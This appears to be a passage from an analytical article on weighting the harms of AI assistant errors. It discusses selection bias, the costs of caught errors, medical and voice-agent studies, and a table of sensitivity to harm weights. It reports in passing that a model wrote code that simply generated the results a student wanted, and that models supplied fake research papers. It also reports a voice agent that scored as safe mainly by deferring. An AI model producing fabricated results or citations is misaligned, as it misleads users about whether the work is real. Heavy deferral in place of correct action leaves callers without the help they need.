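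The same selection affects complaints, incident reports and malpractice claims, and it can bias an estimate in either direction. Suppose that 90 of every 100 undetected errors do 1 unit of harm each and the other 10 do 50 units each, so the average is 5.9. If 2% of the minor errors and half of the serious ones are eventually discovered, a register of known errors will contain about seven cases with an average harm of 37. A developer who used that average would set the harm weight more than six times too high. A developer who added up all the harm in the register and divided it by the 100 errors would get about 2.5, less than half the true figure.

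If serious errors were harder to discover, for example because everyone blamed the disease for harm caused by a subtly wrong diagnosis, even the average in the register could be too low. More records of the same kind would not show the direction of the bias. A random sample of accepted answers would be more informative. Among 1,000 accepted answers from Model B, a reliable check should find about 172 errors, including the harmless ones that nobody reports, and researchers could then ask users what they did with each answer. This follow-up takes much more work than counting complaints, and it will still miss harm that appears years later.

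### What a caught error costs

The losses from errors that people catch also matter, since Model A makes many more of these errors. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students in 2025 about how they work with language models. The paper distinguishes failed output, which creates extra work, from harmful output, whose consequences a new prompt can't undo. One student asked a model how to sterilise frogs for the laboratory, and it recommended ethanol, which would have killed the frogs.

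Failures that did no lasting harm could still take up a lot of time. A student who used a chatbot for statistics spent two hours on prompts for one operation without success, then learned it from documentation and videos in 30 minutes. If a good answer would have saved those 30 minutes, the failure wasted four times that. The same student had also accepted code containing a function that simply generated the results the student wanted to see. The fault was discovered only because the graph stayed the same when the data changed.

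Of the 36 students interviewed, 31 said they checked answers outside the model, 12 compared several models, and 22 had stopped using a model for particular tasks. One of those 22 stopped asking for research papers because sorting out the fake ones took as long as finding real ones. Twenty students said their thinking or skills had weakened, which could make later errors harder to catch. These figures count students who mentioned something in an interview, so they don't measure how many hours checking takes. The students were using 2025 models.

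A made-up example shows why those hours matter. Suppose that each accepted correct answer saves 6 minutes, judging any answer takes 2, and each rejected answer wastes another 4. Before subtracting the time lost to undetected errors, Model A saves a net 780 minutes per 1,000 answers and Model B saves 2,026. Model A is therefore worth using only if each undetected error wastes less than 6.5 minutes on average, and Model B only if each wastes less than about 13.

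Model A would do better than Model B only if an undetected error lost more than about 37 minutes, and at that point users would be better off with neither. If an undetected error lost less than about 21 minutes, users who believed all of Model B's answers without spending time judging them would gain from it, and would gain more than if they judged either model's answers. Under these assumptions, nobody should keep Model A. The argument for an older assistant with more obvious errors depends on people being able to spot and replace its bad answers quickly.

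### How far the weights change the conclusions

Every method leaves the harm weight uncertain, so it helps to know which conclusions depend on it. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied five AI models that answer questions about medical images, and several methods of estimating how likely each answer is to be right. They asked what share of the answers a hospital could accept without review while keeping the error rate among accepted answers at 20% or less. In one analysis, they sorted the questions into three levels of potential harm and weighted the answers 1, 3 or 9 accordingly, so that more serious questions counted more in both the workload and the error rate.

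The ranking of the estimation methods hardly changed, but the usable share fell on SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans. It dropped from 34.6% to 19.9% with the best method, and from 25.1% to 12.1% with a simple one based on the probabilities of the model's words. On another set, GMAI-MMBench, the simple method's share rose slightly, from 10.9% to 12.4%.

The difference comes from where the models make their errors. On SLAKE, they answered 79% of the least serious questions correctly but only 43% of the most serious. On GMAI-MMBench, they answered 38% of the least serious questions correctly and 50% of the most serious, because they were better at diagnosing disease than at judging image quality. Weighting serious errors more heavily makes an assistant look worse only if it errs more often on serious questions, and a developer has to check that for each use. A language model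 drafted the three levels of harm, and no clinician validated them. The shares are also upper limits, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same answers they scored.

In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026), the penalty for caution mattered more than the severity of the errors. The study tested 28 voice agents on phone calls in which the sound changes what the agent should do. For example, a customer agrees to have the electricity cut off while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Errors on life-safety calls had a weight of 10, those involving fraud or financial loss had a weight of 5, and so on down to 1 for poor service. Within each call, carrying out an unsafe request counted as a full error, while asking a clarifying question or handing the call to a person counted as a tenth of one.

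Replacing the severity weights with a flatter scale from 5 to 1 did not change the ranking. Counting a deferral as half an error changed the order in the middle of the ranking, as did counting only unsafe actions as errors. When a deferral counted as half an error, one agent ranked among the three safest because it asked for clarification on 73% of the calls that needed protective action, although it did the right thing on only 9% of all calls.

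All the agents faced the same calls, so severity weights can change their ranking only if some agents fail mainly on serious calls and others on trivial ones. A penalty for deferral falls mostly on the agents that defer most, and a penalty for detected errors falls mainly on Model A. Developers tend to argue about the worst errors, but the penalty for small errors may deserve as much attention.

### Reporting a range of weights

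A developer can show this dependence by giving results for several harm weights and losses from rejection. The table does this for users who judge every answer and lose as much by rejecting a correct answer as by rejecting a wrong one. Each cell shows the better model and its value per 1,000 answers, where one accepted correct answer is worth 1.

| Harm weight | Rejection loses nothing | Rejection loses 0.25 | Rejection loses 0.5 |
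|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model B, 587 | Model B, 561 | Model B, 535 |
| 2 | Model B, 433 | Model B, 407 | Model B, 381 |
| 4 | Model A, 150 | Model B, 99 | Model B, 73 |
| 8 | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The table should give the models' values as well as the names of the winners, because the names alone don't show that at a weight of 4 the better model is barely worth having. The developer should also state the weight at which Model B stops being the best choice, which is 3.3, 4.3 or 4.5 depending on the column, and give its margin of error. Above that weight, Model A is the best choice in the first two columns, but in the third users are better off with neither model. Each end of the range needs a source, such as hours of rework for the low end and a survey of the people who would suffer the harm for the high end, so that others can see what it includes.

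To choose between the models, a developer needs to know how likely each weight is, as well as the range of possible weights. When harms add up, the best model depends on the average weight. Suppose that rejected answers lose nothing, and that a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the weight is 2 and a 20% chance that it is 12. The average is 4, so Model A is the better choice, with an expected value of 150 per 1,000 answers, although Model B would be better in the more likely case. If the developer could first find out the weight, it would release Model B if the weight was 2 and neither model if it was 12, for an expected value of about 346. Knowing the weight would therefore add about 196, which is more than the expected value of either model without that knowledge.
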